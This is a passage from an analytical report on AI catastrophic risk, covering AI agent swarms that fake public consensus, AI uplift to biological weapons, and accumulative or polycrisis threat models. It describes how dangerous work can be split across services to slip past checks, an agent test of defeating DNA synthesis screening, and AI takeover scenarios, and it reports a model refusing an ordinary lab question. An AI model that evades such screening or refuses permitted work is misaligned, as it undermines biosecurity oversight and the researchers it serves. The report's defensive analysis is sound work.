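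### A possible route to catastrophe

False agreement about a railway is bad for a town but very far from mass death. A swarm could contribute to a catastrophe only if it led people to do something dangerous or fail to do something essential. Apart from false information that disrupts infrastructure, markets or the response to a disease, the most plausible route is political violence in a country already close to conflict.

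Schroeder and colleagues suggest one scenario in which AI agents use many accounts to spread doubt about an election commission or the courts, and part of the public comes to accept "emergency" measures such as postponing a vote or rejecting its result. The agents would not have to persuade most people, since it might be enough to convince a government that its supporters would tolerate such a step, or an armed group that the public was behind it. This could lead to fighting even if the support did not exist.

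Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues examine Mali and Ethiopia, where online campaigns are already part of armed conflicts. During Ethiopia's war of 2020–2022, the government and its supporters used Twitter to portray the Tigray People's Liberation Front as a threat to the nation's existence, and some hashtags were used to spread ethnic hatred. Some researchers estimate that the war killed hundreds of thousands of people. How much online campaigning added to the death toll is unknown, and the war had many other causes, but it shows that conflicts involving such campaigns can be catastrophic.

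A swarm cannot directly reach people who are offline, but it may still influence what they hear on the radio. The International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, estimated that 36% of people in its Africa region used the internet in 2025, compared with 74% worldwide. Radio is still the most widely used source of news in the 38 African countries that the research network Afrobarometer surveyed in 2024–2025. The people who are online include many journalists, officials and politicians, who may mistake a false consensus for public opinion and repeat it on the radio, where listeners have no way to notice that the original accounts were fake.

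Ethiopia's government also has what researchers call a "media army" of officials, activists and paid influencers. AI would make this work cheaper, but such a government can already fill a debate with its own messages. A small armed group with few supporters might gain more from a swarm of AI agents, because it doesn't have enough people to look popular without one.

Every step on this route is uncertain. Enough of the right people have to see the posts, mistake them for public opinion and act on them, at a time when violence is already possible and nobody with authority steps in. No known AI campaign has come close to completing this route. Someone would probably have to choose the moment and the target, so the adversary view fits public information better than power grids. AI services that repeat one another's errors could make a dangerous rumour more believable, but they would rarely keep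 it going for months despite corrections.

### Detecting coordination

Platforms usually look for behaviour that would be very unlikely if accounts were independent, such as hundreds of them sharing the same links in the same order. The advantage over judging content is that a platform does not have to decide what is true. Meta's removal of most of IntelEye's accounts suggests that this method still works against some AI agents.

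In the simulation by Orlando and colleagues, the AI campaigners were rather conspicuous. The similarity between their posts was 0.89 on a scale where 1 means identical, compared with 0.62 for the simulated ordinary users, and the campaigners' posts became slightly more similar as they coordinated more. However, their instructions did not tell them to avoid detection. Schroeder and colleagues expect attackers to train swarms to imitate real grassroots movements, whose members also post similar things at the same time.

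Even a detector with a low error rate can flag more real accounts than fake ones, because real accounts greatly outnumber fake ones. Suppose, for illustration, that 100,000 of a platform's 100 million accounts belong to swarms. A detector that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags only 1% of real accounts would flag 90,000 fake accounts and 999,000 real ones, so only about one in twelve flagged accounts would be fake. Platforms should therefore look for clusters of suspicious accounts and investigate before deleting anything. Detectors are likely to make more mistakes in languages for which AI tools have little training text. Swarms may also write badly in those languages, though an operator can hire local people to correct the text.

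Removing accounts can also provoke governments. Before Uganda's election in 2021, Facebook suspended accounts linked to the government, which then blocked Facebook for everyone. Platforms have a financial reason to hesitate, because fake accounts add to the engagement figures their income depends on. Schroeder and colleagues therefore want independent audits and financial penalties, such as exclusion from advertising markets, but they warn that governments could use badly designed rules against platforms they dislike.

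### Provenance, proof of personhood and labels

Provenance is a reliable record of where content came from, which helps honest publishers prove that their material is genuine. For example, a camera can attach a cryptographic signature to a photograph, and a newspaper can use it to show that nobody has altered the image. This does little to expose dishonest publishers, because they can leave the signature out. A missing signature does not prove deception, since the picture may be old or may have lost its record when someone took a screenshot. Provenance is harder to establish for text, because anyone can retype it without the record.

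Proof of personhood would let users show that they are real, distinct people without necessarily revealing their names, which would make it harder for one operator to open thousands of accounts. But many people have no identity documents, and biometric checks create privacy risks. Activists in repressive countries also need accounts that the authorities cannot trace to them, so Schroeder and colleagues favour systems that allow verified users to stay anonymous.

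Even a perfect check at registration would not stop operators from renting or buying accounts afterwards, as IntelEye did. If a verified account cost $10, 10,000 would cost $100,000. That would deter a hobbyist, but Rybar proposed one campaign in Africa with an annual budget of up to $600,000, according to Dagens. Regular re-verification would raise the cost further, but it would not affect real people who knowingly post AI-written propaganda under their own names.

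Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act, which has applied since August 2026, requires companies to make sure people know when they are talking to an AI system, unless this is obvious. Makers of generative AI must mark its output in a form that machines can detect, although amendments gave systems already on the market a few more months to comply. People who use AI to make deepfakes must disclose it. They must also disclose AI-written text that informs the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility.

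These duties will mostly affect people who are not trying to deceive anyone. A covert operator outside Europe who runs a modified open-weight model has no reason to obey them, and a fake institute could claim that its editors had reviewed every article. The labels may also do little to protect readers. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive.

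The marks on AI-written text could be more useful to other AI services. A service that recognised five of six reports as AI-written could look for the source behind them instead of treating them as confirmation. Most accidental repetition passes through ordinary commercial products, whose makers must mark their output. For this to work, the marks would have to survive copying and editing. AI services would also have to check for them, which the marking duty does not require.

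### Researchers' access to platform data

Platforms hold most of the evidence that could settle the dispute over swarms of AI agents, including who saw a campaign's posts, how often, and what they did next. Olejnik and colleagues used simulation partly because access to such data is restricted and fragmented. An outside researcher may see a suspicious account on one platform and have no way to find related accounts on another.

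The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to share data with approved researchers who study risks to society, and the procedure for requesting non-public data opened in October 2025. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data and partly because its blue "verified" badge misled users about whose identity it had checked. The fine shows that the rules have some force, but also that researchers may not get the access the law grants them. Approval also takes time, so an election campaign may be over before a researcher receives any data.

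Schroeder and colleagues propose an international "AI Influence Observatory", a network of universities, charities and other bodies that would collect evidence in a common form and publish verified incident reports. Its most valuable contribution might be to report failed influence campaigns as carefully as successful ones. Platforms and AI companies mainly publicise the campaigns they catch, which are probably the clumsier ones, while officials have reasons to stress the most alarming. If platforms also disclosed how many real people each campaign reached, and whether those people later behaved differently from similar users, researchers could distinguish a swarm with a thousand accounts and no audience from a much smaller one that changed how a community saw itself.

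## What linked AI services add to biological risk

An attack with an infectious agent, unlike a national blackout or a propaganda campaign, might have to succeed only once, because the disease then spreads by itself. This makes biology the domain where a small group could most plausibly cause mass death. But the group would first have to do difficult physical work, and AI services help much less with that than with planning and design. Linked services add a separate problem, because each may handle one harmless-looking part of a project whose purpose none of them can detect.

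### The stages between an idea and harm

*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) describes the steps leading to the release of a biological agent: gathering information, designing the agent, obtaining materials, making and testing it, and producing more of it. A vaccine project involves most of the same steps, so governments cannot simply ban the tools.

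AI services help most in the early stages of biological work. A chat service can find and explain papers, plan an experiment and suggest why it failed. Models trained on proteins or genomes can propose new sequences. Researchers have used such models to write complete genomes for viruses that infect only bacteria, and 16 of the viruses worked. According to Chan and colleagues, no published study has yet shown AI designing a new human pathogen that worked in the laboratory.

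Biological designs that look good on a computer often fail in the laboratory. *Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories* (Delley, Coller and colleagues, 2026) notes that even in the best current projects to design proteins that attach to a chosen target, 60% to more than 80% of the top-ranked designs typically fail when tested.

AI agents can also write programs for laboratory robots, and an agent that can order office supplies can fill in a form for laboratory supplies. But people still have to set up the laboratory, prepare the samples and recognise when something has gone wrong. These tasks require skill acquired through practice, which biologists call "tacit knowledge".

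The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that several specialists in biological risk point to Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that killed 13 people and injured thousands with nerve gas in 1995. The cult had money and trained scientists, but its attempts at biological weapons before the gas attack failed. They worry that AI could supply whatever such a group lacked. AI services could already provide much of the information it might need, but they would help less if it lacked practical skill.

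The hardest stage limits how much help with the other stages can raise a group's chance of success. In a made-up example, a group has a 40% chance of getting the planning right, a 40% chance of getting the design right and a 5% chance of succeeding in the laboratory. Its overall chance is 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.05, or 0.8%. If AI raises the first two figures to 90%, the overall chance rises to about 4%. That is about five times as high, but the group would still probably fail, and even perfect planning and design would only raise its chance to 5%.

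The hardest stage also differs between groups. Chan and colleagues expect lone actors to gain mainly information and help with problems, but to remain limited by their expertise and the physical work. Organised groups can pool skills and equipment, so they can use the same information more effectively. States gain less in relative terms because they already have specialists, though a small improvement could have larger consequences. Insiders, such as employees of a legitimate laboratory, already have the access that many safeguards are meant to control.

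### When each service sees only a part

Research is increasingly divided among many parties. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Tomašev, Franklin et al., 2026) describes research plans as sequences of tasks that people and AI agents delegate to one another, sometimes across several institutions. For example, a small vaccine company might use one AI service to review the literature and another to design a protein, then order DNA from a supplier and pay an outside laboratory to run the tests. The company would have good commercial reasons not to tell any of them the whole plan.

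Splitting a project across several AI services makes it very hard for any one provider to recognise that the project is dangerous, even if each provider judges its own part correctly. Suppose, using invented numbers, that one project in a million is dangerous, and that a certain request is three times as likely to come from a dangerous project as from an ordinary one. A provider that sees only this request should put the danger at about three in a million, which is too low to justify refusing. But suppose all the project's requests together are 100,000 times as likely to come from a dangerous project as from an ordinary one. Anyone who saw them all should put the danger at about 9%, which is easily enough to justify a telephone call.

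AI agents routinely break large jobs into smaller ones, so dangerous work can be hidden this way even if nobody intends to hide it. Mahaboob Ali, Delhibabu and Nelson (2026) point out in *BioFirewall* that risk can build up over many steps without being visible in any single response, so a check that looks at one item at a time will miss it.

Dividing a project also has disadvantages for an attacker. More companies keep records of it, and more people may become suspicious. Someone also has to know how the parts fit together, which a novice does not. A coordinating AI agent might supply that knowledge, but then the agent's developer could see most of the plan. The coordinating agent is therefore a particularly good place for a safeguard, as long as its developer still controls it.

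The problem follows clearly from how the services work, but there is little evidence of how much it matters in practice. The main published experiments test one model or one person at a time, and none has measured whether services from several companies would together complete a project that each would refuse as a whole. Homeland Security News Wire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* states that there is no public evidence of an AI agent starting a biological weapons project on its own, obtaining materials for one or releasing a pathogen. The article's greater concern is that agents with broad research goals and weak supervision might take dangerous steps that nobody requested. The attack on Hugging Face makes that concern more credible, although the agents in that attack never had to do anything outside a computer.

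### AI agents against experts

The strongest evidence that agents can do skilled biological work comes from *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026), a set of three tests developed mostly by researchers at the biosecurity organisation SecureBio. In one test, an agent designs pieces of DNA that a laboratory could join together. In another, it programs a robot to join them. The third measures whether an agent could defeat synthesis screening, the checks that suppliers make on DNA orders and the customers who place them.

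The human experts had a doctorate in a relevant field or equivalent experience, and at least two years of Python programming. They had up to five hours for each task and could not use AI. On a scale from 0 to 1, they averaged 0.33 for designing the DNA and 0.20 for programming the robot. The eight AI models scored between 0.70 and 1.00 on the design task and between 0.51 and 1.00 on the robot task.

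Liu and colleagues report that every model beat the median expert on all three tasks, but they left out attempts that a model refused. Three of the eight models refused every attempt at the screening task, and a fourth refused more than 90% of the time. That task was the hardest of the three for the models that attempted it, apparently because it called for new ideas while the other two drew on published methods. The refusals are mildly encouraging about safeguards, because Liu and colleagues had worded the task to conceal its purpose and several of the newer models detected it anyway.

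The researchers tested the robot programs outside a simulation by giving an older OpenAI model photographs of a real robot and a set of harmless DNA. A person loaded the model's programs and sent back any error messages, but did not correct the programs. The robot assembled the right DNA in all three experiments.

The comparison with experts is limited because only 9 to 13 experts completed each task, and every task required coding. Biologists would normally design DNA with a purpose-built tool, and some of the experts lost marks through programming mistakes. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that this may have made the experts look worse than they are. The tests also cover only a few of the stages, and in the robot experiment a person prepared the laboratory.

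AI also helps beginners with biology tasks done on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Chan et al., 2026) reports that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. The study was fairly small. Ten people without a scientific background did the written and multiple-choice tasks over two months, and 47 with scientific training and programming experience did the longer tasks, typically one each.

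### What novices managed in a laboratory

Uplift is how much more a person achieves with AI help than with ordinary sources. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial of its kind, which measured uplift in a real laboratory. The trial randomly assigned 153 people with almost no laboratory experience to two groups. Both groups could use the internet, including videos, but only one could use AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The developers' safety classifiers were off, so refusals should not explain the results.

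Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on five tasks that used safe materials and together represented skills needed to make a virus. The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). This difference is far too small to show that AI made people worse.

The participants with AI did better in some other respects. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of them succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the other group, and they succeeded about six days sooner. More of them also reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. After the trial, Hong and colleagues combined the results from all five tasks and estimated that AI makes success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI could do anything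 from modestly reducing the chance of success to more than doubling it.

If a gain of 1.4 times applied separately to each of three consecutive tasks, the chance of completing all three would nearly triple. The same analysis estimated a gain of only about 1.3 times for the core sequence, again with a wide range. The trial therefore found no evidence that small gains multiply along the sequence, but so few people finished the sequence that the trial could easily have missed such an effect. It had only about a 36% chance of detecting even a doubling of the odds of success.

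Success rates were low in both groups, and lower than specialists and skilled forecasters had expected. They had predicted that 12% of people without AI and 27% of those with it would complete the core tasks, and they especially overestimated how much AI would help. The trial was easier than a real project in some ways, because participants had a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to obtain materials or combine the steps into one continuous process. But a determined group could work for longer than eight weeks and could include someone with training.

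Researchers disagree about why AI helped so little. One explanation is that people learn laboratory work by watching and practising. Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single AI model, and in the cell-growing task, people who used AI more did no better. *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, by Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, offers another explanation. This SecureBio and RAND analysis of the participants' conversations found that the models had often given wrong advice. The models of 2026 were more accurate.

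The cause matters because better models can correct wrong advice. The trial's result may already be out of date if bad advice was the main obstacle, but it may remain a fair guide for some time if the main obstacle was a lack of practice. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, also from SecureBio, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak argue that biosecurity professionals may be relying too much on inexperience as protection. They draw on about 60 years of combined laboratory experience, not on a new experiment. More accurate advice would probably help novices, but nobody can tell how much from the advice alone, because novices still have to carry it out.

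### What developers conclude about newer models

Anthropic uses two thresholds for the help its models could give with chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 for known weapons and CB-2 for novel ones. It has used stricter safeguards against the CB-1 risk since May 2025, when it could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 required them. In June 2026, Anthropic wrote in its system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, a report on the models' tests and risks, that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". The company still judged that the model had not crossed CB-2.

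The two statements are compatible, because a model can save experts a good deal of time without making a new kind of weapon possible. But the company that sells the model made the judgement that it does not reach CB-2, and outsiders cannot repeat all of the tests. A precautionary decision does not show that a model has a dangerous ability, only that its developer could not confidently rule it out.

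OpenAI has begun to test later stages of research. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, describes one test in which the research company Sequitur measured how much of a laboratory project GPT-6.2 Astra could carry out by itself. In simulation, the model had to modify the DNA of three harmless organisms and plan how to check the results. Another test measured how well a model could predict the outcomes of unpublished experiments, using 21 results from seven academics. Both tests are exploratory, and 21 results are too few to establish how reliable a model's predictions are.

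Simulations also leave out much of the mess of real laboratory work. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* notes that existing tests often use charts and images that scientists selected for publication, whereas a working laboratory produces failed experiments, unclear images and conflicting observations. OpenAI's new benchmark, BioBasicsBench, has 100 routine tasks based on raw experimental data. This is a useful improvement, but reading a blurred image correctly does not show that a model can prepare the sample.

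No published trial has tested novices using 2026 models in a real laboratory. The 2025 trial and *ABC-Bench* did not use teams or test whether AI helps people obtain materials. A better trial would compare novices, trained students and small mixed groups, each with and without AI, on a complete but harmless project. It would also give some participants several linked services instead of one chat service, because the combined effect could be larger than tests of a single service would show.

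Britain may be well placed to run such a trial. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports that the country has set up an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million from the government and up to £200 million committed by OpenAI and Anthropic. Their involvement should give researchers access to the newest models, but because the lab depends on the two companies for much of its money, it will need clear rules about publishing results they dislike.

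Some forecasts go further than this evidence. Jason Hausenloy of the Center for AI Safety, a research charity, told the Irish Times that his organisation expects a sudden jump in AI's biological abilities. He also said that another disruption on the scale of the Hugging Face attack, or a serious bioweapon incident, was possible within a year. The jump is plausible, since much the same thing happened with hacking. But hacking takes place entirely on computers, where agents can try again within seconds, whereas a failed biology experiment can take days and use up materials.

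### Accidents in automated laboratories

An automated laboratory could also cause harm by accident, because an agent can write valid code that is impossible or unsafe for a robot to carry out. Delley and colleagues built a system called VERID that tests each set of commands on a virtual copy of the laboratory before a robot runs it. In one test, an agent tried to lower eight pipettes into a container. The row of pipettes was at least 72.0 mm long and the container was 71.2 mm, so VERID rejected the command and the agent switched to seven pipettes.

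The virtual copy did not catch every error. In another test, an agent's dilutions came out far too strong because each step carried over about 70% of the dye instead of half. The agent suspected poor mixing, but a person had to watch the video to find the full cause. These experiments used only water and dye, so mistakes could do little harm. Most laboratory accidents with biological material would also stay small, because few laboratories handle anything that spreads easily between people. Those that do have good reason to keep a person in charge of any step that could release it.

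### Screening orders for DNA and RNA

Synthesis screening applies when a design on a computer is about to become physical material. It is valuable because a supplier can check an order in the same way whether the customer used an AI model with safeguards, one without them or none at all.

On November 5, 2026, the United States made screening, which had been voluntary, compulsory for part of its market. According to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of reporting by *Science*, researchers with federal funding will have to buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and the machines that make them, from approved suppliers. Those suppliers must verify their customers and check orders for dangerous sequences. The policy takes effect in stages over 340 days, so it will not apply in full until October 2027.

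The U.S. DNA screening policy doesn't cover people who work without federal money or buyers in other countries. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology hopes that suppliers will now screen all their customers, which might be simpler for them than running two systems. NTI, a charity that works on nuclear and biological threats, considers the system for federally funded science workable. Its *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* argues that Congress should extend the rules to everyone, and that the text of such a law already exists.

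Enforcement may be a more immediate difficulty. The government has given most of the work to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and Drew Endy of Stanford University warns that the agency has little time and uncertain funding. Approving a supplier achieves much less if nobody checks its work afterwards.

Neither Britain nor the EU had a binding screening requirement in force when the American policy appeared. Britain published voluntary guidance for suppliers in October 2024. The European Commission proposed compulsory screening in December 2025 as part of its Biotech Act, but the European Parliament and the member states must agree before it becomes law. American rules may influence foreign suppliers sooner. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, expects some of them to adopt American standards to sell in the United States. This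 incentive would affect large exporters most and would have little effect on suppliers that sell only in their own country.

Suppliers have traditionally compared orders with lists of known dangers. Chan and colleagues want them to screen by function as well, by estimating what an ordered sequence would do. This should matter more as AI produces designs that do not resemble anything on a list. There is some evidence that suppliers can adapt quickly. Researchers used AI to test existing screening tools and privately reported the gaps they found, and the revised tools detected substantially more.

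Function is hard to predict, though. In tests by Mahaboob Ali and colleagues, a program that judges proteins by function detected 72% of harmless stand-ins for dangerous ones and wrongly flagged about 1.1% of ordinary proteins. The true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 43% to 89%. If ten orders in every million were dangerous, a program with these error rates would catch about seven of them and wrongly flag about 11,000 ordinary orders. Suppliers would need trained people to review the flagged orders, which small suppliers might not be able to afford. Screening by function also doesn't stop customers from using suppliers that do not screen at all.

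Suppliers would be more likely to recognise a divided project if they could compare orders with one another. Customers may object, because an order can reveal a company's research plans. SecureDNA, an existing screening system, checks an order against a list of hazards without revealing either the order or the list, so some useful checks can preserve confidentiality. Divided projects would be even easier to recognise if AI companies shared records as well as DNA suppliers.

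### Controlling tools, designs and laboratories

Controlled access is a safeguard at the earliest stages. A developer can offer its most capable biological tools only to researchers it has vetted, and monitor their use. The Irish Times reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all run such programmes. Access to data can also be restricted, for example by leaving information about dangerous viruses out of a model's training or by sharing it only with approved laboratories.

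Many tools are already beyond this kind of control. Chan and colleagues cite a survey that found 1,107 AI-based biological tools in 76 countries. Of the 57 advanced tools the survey examined closely, 82.5% had at least one component that anyone could download. Leaving out training data is also incomplete protection, because researchers have partly restored abilities that a developer tried to keep out of a model. Access controls therefore work best for new tools whose developers decide before release who may use them.

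Strict controls can also drive legitimate researchers away. *Asking open models about molecular biology* (bede.im, 2026) describes a scientist's test of several models, in which Claude Opus 5.5 refused an ordinary question about preparing medical samples. All the open models answered it, and a molecular biologist scored two of the answers at 85%. The test used one question and one judge, so it is weak evidence of how often such refusals occur. When researchers switch to an unmonitored model for convenience, the original model's developer also has less information about what ordinary biological work looks like.

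Signed design records would add a safeguard between designing something and ordering it. The design tool would check a plan and attach a cryptographic signature, which a supplier or laboratory could use to confirm that the plan had passed the check and had not been altered. *BioFirewall* is a working prototype for plans to edit human genomes. It can approve a plan, refuse it or send it to a person for review. It also keeps a record of earlier requests, and in tests it detected the kinds of divided task its designers had prepared it for. *BioFirewall* is one of the few safeguards aimed directly at divided tasks, although it can check only the requests that pass through it.

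This work is at an early stage. In tests, the prototype in *BioFirewall* refused none of 288 legitimate plans. If the plans are independent, the true rate of wrongful refusals is probably below about 1%. But all 288 came from three templates, and if each template counts as one test, the rate could be as high as 63%. The prototype also does not cover pathogens, which Mahaboob Ali and colleagues leave to DNA suppliers.

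This safeguard does not cover people who use design tools that don't sign their work. As with photographs, a missing signature proves nothing by itself. Signatures would be much more useful if suppliers required them for certain kinds of order, but scientists with older tools or handmade designs would then need another way to show that their work was legitimate.

Cloud laboratories run experiments for customers who send instructions over the internet. Checks at these laboratories cover the making and testing stages, where practical skill matters most. A cloud laboratory could verify its customers, have a biosafety specialist approve unfamiliar work and require a person's permission before any risky step. Chan and colleagues recommend similar measures for AI agents that control laboratory equipment, along with complete records and permissions limited to what each task needs. These checks are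 especially important because a cloud laboratory could give a novice the practical skill that the 2025 trial found to be scarce. The checks don't apply to a group with its own laboratory, and an employee may be able to avoid those designed for customers.

According to Hindustan Times, RAND holds that no single safeguard can stop people from using AI to develop weapons, so governments need several layers. Layers are less effective if they depend on the same information. If four safeguards each stop half of all dangerous projects and work independently, about 6% of the projects get past all four. But if three of them rely on the same check of a customer's identity, anyone who passes it passes all three, and 25% get through. This is a common-cause failure, and insiders are the most likely to benefit from it. The remedy is to combine checks on people with checks on designs, orders and experiments.

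### Detecting an outbreak early

Disease surveillance can detect an outbreak after a pathogen has been released. Hospitals report unusual illnesses, and laboratories test patients or sewage for signs of disease. Surveillance can't prevent the first infections, but it helps with natural outbreaks and accidents as well as attacks, and it doesn't depend on knowing which AI service or supplier someone used.

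Early detection is most valuable when a disease spreads fast. If cases double every five days, there are a quarter as many when the alarm is raised ten days sooner, and doctors have a much better chance of tracing the people who were exposed. AI services could help by noticing similar reports from different hospitals. They could also raise false alarms together if they share a model or repeat one another's reports, so health agencies still need laboratory confirmation.

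People who live far from a clinic or a testing laboratory fall outside most surveillance, as do travellers who become ill after they leave. An alarm is also of limited use unless a health agency can act on it and the public trusts the agency, and false information during an outbreak could undermine that trust. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University supports synthesis screening but calls it only one of many measures, and wants more money for vaccines and hospital preparedness. Her argument is strong because vaccines and prepared hospitals would save lives in a natural pandemic, even if no one ever used AI to cause an outbreak.

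## Whether harms in the three domains would make each other worse

To stop an outbreak, a health agency needs electricity for its laboratories and a public that believes its advice. A long power cut or a loss of trust could therefore prevent it from containing an outbreak that it otherwise would have. Some philosophers argue that AI could cause many such harms at once, and that harms that are each survivable alone could combine into a catastrophe. There is good evidence for several of the links between one harm and another, but very little for long chains of them.

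### Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts two ways AI might cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or an irreversible decline of humanity. Under the decisive hypothesis, the catastrophe is a sudden, enormous event, usually caused by a superintelligent AI that pursues its goal with no regard for people. Under the accumulative hypothesis, many smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until it collapses after an event it would once have survived. Kasirzadeh compares this to climate change, where emissions that seem minor individually have a large combined effect.

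The accumulative hypothesis has three main premises: many different AI systems cause local disruptions; these disruptions spread through particular groups of connected systems, not everywhere at once; and when they meet, they amplify one another and reduce society's ability to correct itself. The argument depends most on the last premise, because the disruptions would not accumulate if society recovered fully after each one.

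Kasirzadeh illustrates the idea with a scenario set in 2040. Deepfakes have polluted public debate, automation has eliminated nearly 40% of pre-2025 jobs, and governments watch their citizens constantly. An AI-driven cyberattack then blacks out parts of three continents. Markets crash, riots follow, distrust prevents a coordinated response, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

This scenario is a thought experiment, and Kasirzadeh doesn't estimate how likely it is or when it might happen. She claims only that there is no inherent reason to think the accumulative hypothesis less plausible than the decisive one, which she doesn't reject. She also leaves open how anyone would recognise that society was approaching the critical threshold.

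The scenario fits the hypothesis less well than it first appears. Kasirzadeh writes that a modest disturbance could bring down a weakened society, but the attack in her scenario leaves billions of people without power, compared with 100 million in GovAI's $100 billion scenario. Cutting off power to billions would be a catastrophe even in a healthy society. Small laboratories in her version of 2040 use AI to develop deadlier pathogens, but no pathogen contributes to the final collapse.

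Other writers have adopted the distinction, though not always with the same meaning. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) sorts society-wide risks into decisive and accumulative ones. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) uses "accumulative" more narrowly, for harm that builds up as people use AI systems repeatedly, such as a gradual loss of privacy.

### Bales' polycrisis

A polycrisis is a set of crises that do more damage together than they would separately. *A polycrisis threat model for AI* (Bales, 2025) divides the argument about AI into three claims: that AI will cause several distinct kinds of harm, that interactions will make the total much worse than the sum of the separate harms, and that the result will be bad enough to cause or constitute an existential catastrophe.

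Bales assumes that no single actor comes to dominate the world, that change stays slow enough for people to follow, and that AI agents don't pursue their goals without limit. These assumptions rule out the usual stories about a sudden AI takeover, so his argument should interest people who find those stories far-fetched.

For the second claim, Bales proposes a general mechanism instead of examining every pair of harms. The mechanism is that one harm could reduce society's capacity to deal with all the others. Unemployment and inequality could cause unrest that weakens the state. Repeated emergencies could use up money, staff and patience. Rich people could protect themselves and lose interest in solving the problem. Disinformation could prevent people from agreeing on what the problem is.

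Bales claims only that a polycrisis is plausible enough to deserve study, not that it is inevitable or even more likely than not. He acknowledges that harms can also reduce one another, as when a dramatic accident leads to careful regulation, but he mostly sets such cases aside to focus on how things could go very wrong. That focus is reasonable for a warning, but it means his paper doesn't estimate the overall effect.

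His first claim has become easier to accept since he finished the paper in February 2025. At that time, he described language models' hacking abilities as rudimentary and their persuasiveness as roughly equal to people's, but tests in 2026 found the models better at both. These results are not evidence for his second claim, however, because harms can grow without interacting.

Bales' three routes to catastrophe are an extreme concentration of power, a gradual loss of human control over decisions, and an AI takeover that succeeds because society is already weak. He mentions only in a footnote that a weakened society would be more vulnerable to pandemics and nuclear war, though this possibility matters most for infrastructure, information and biology.

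### Power, hospitals and laboratories

The best-measured link is the effect of power cuts on health. Brooke Anderson and Michelle Bell found that deaths in New York City rose by 28%, or about 90 more than expected, during the August 2003 blackout in the north-eastern United States.

Hurricane Maria caused much longer power cuts when it wrecked Puerto Rico's grid in September 2017. Researchers at George Washington University estimated 2,975 excess deaths over about six months. A separate household survey attributed roughly a third of deaths after the storm to delayed or interrupted medical care. Some people couldn't run breathing equipment, find an open clinic or telephone for help. Hospitals on the mainland also ran short of small bags of saline solution during a severe flu season, because factories in Puerto Rico made many of the bags they used.

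Communications usually fail a few hours after the power does. When Spain and Portugal lost power in April 2025, many phone masts stopped working as their batteries ran down, while hospitals switched to generators. Engineers had restored nearly all the power by the next morning. If they had needed a week, the hospitals would have had to find more fuel for the generators with few working telephones.

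Laboratories need power for freezers, ventilation and testing machines, so a long blackout during an outbreak would slow both testing and vaccine production. But it would also stop work in an attacker's laboratory in the same region and prevent an AI swarm from influencing people whose phones are dead. Overall, a blackout would help defenders if it came before an attacker had finished, but hurt them once the disease had begun to spread.

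*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) classes biological, chemical and nuclear weapons as a "linear" risk, with a direct path from misuse to mass injury and death. That describes a nerve gas attack fairly well. But deaths from an infectious disease also depend on what hospitals and the public do after the release, so the state of infrastructure and public information matters much more.

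### The false report of April 2013

On April 23, 2013, hackers took over the Associated Press (AP) Twitter account and falsely announced that two explosions at the White House had injured President Obama. *Hackers compromise AP Twitter account* (MPR News, 2013) reports that the post came after attempts to trick people on the agency's corporate network into giving up access. The attack had thus spread from computer security to public information before it affected the markets.

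KQED reports that the post went out at 1:07 p.m. and AP published a correction at 1:12 p.m. In between, the Dow Jones index fell by 143.5 points, or 0.98%, and the companies in the S&P 500 briefly lost $136.5 billion in value. Associated Press (2013) reported that the price of oil and the yield on American government bonds also dipped. Newsday put the S&P 500's fall and recovery at about five seconds, but Business Insurance's *Hackers seize AP Twitter feed, send market moving bogus message* describes a three-minute plunge, which fits the times above better. All the main indexes ended the day higher.

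Many traders blamed programs that trade automatically on news, but people were reading the same post, and the published figures don't separate their trades from the programs'. The case shows that one false sentence from a trusted source can move a large market before anyone checks it. The $136.5 billion was a brief fall in prices, and investors who didn't trade during it lost nothing, so the case isn't evidence that such damage lasts.

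The correction worked quickly because the claim was easy to check. Reporters were at the White House, and telephones were working. A false report about a power station would be much harder to correct during a blackout that had cut off the area. A blackout and a false report together could therefore do more harm than either alone, although I know of no recorded case.

False reports have continued to move markets. On April 7, 2025, news organisations repeated an unfounded claim that President Trump was considering a 90-day pause in new tariffs, and American share prices jumped and fell back within minutes. Prices were already unusually volatile that day, which may have magnified the effect. Hilotin's *When fake news meets oil markets* describes similar worries about AI-made reports of attacks on pipelines and tankers. The article does not measure such an effect, and it features a company that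 sells verification software.

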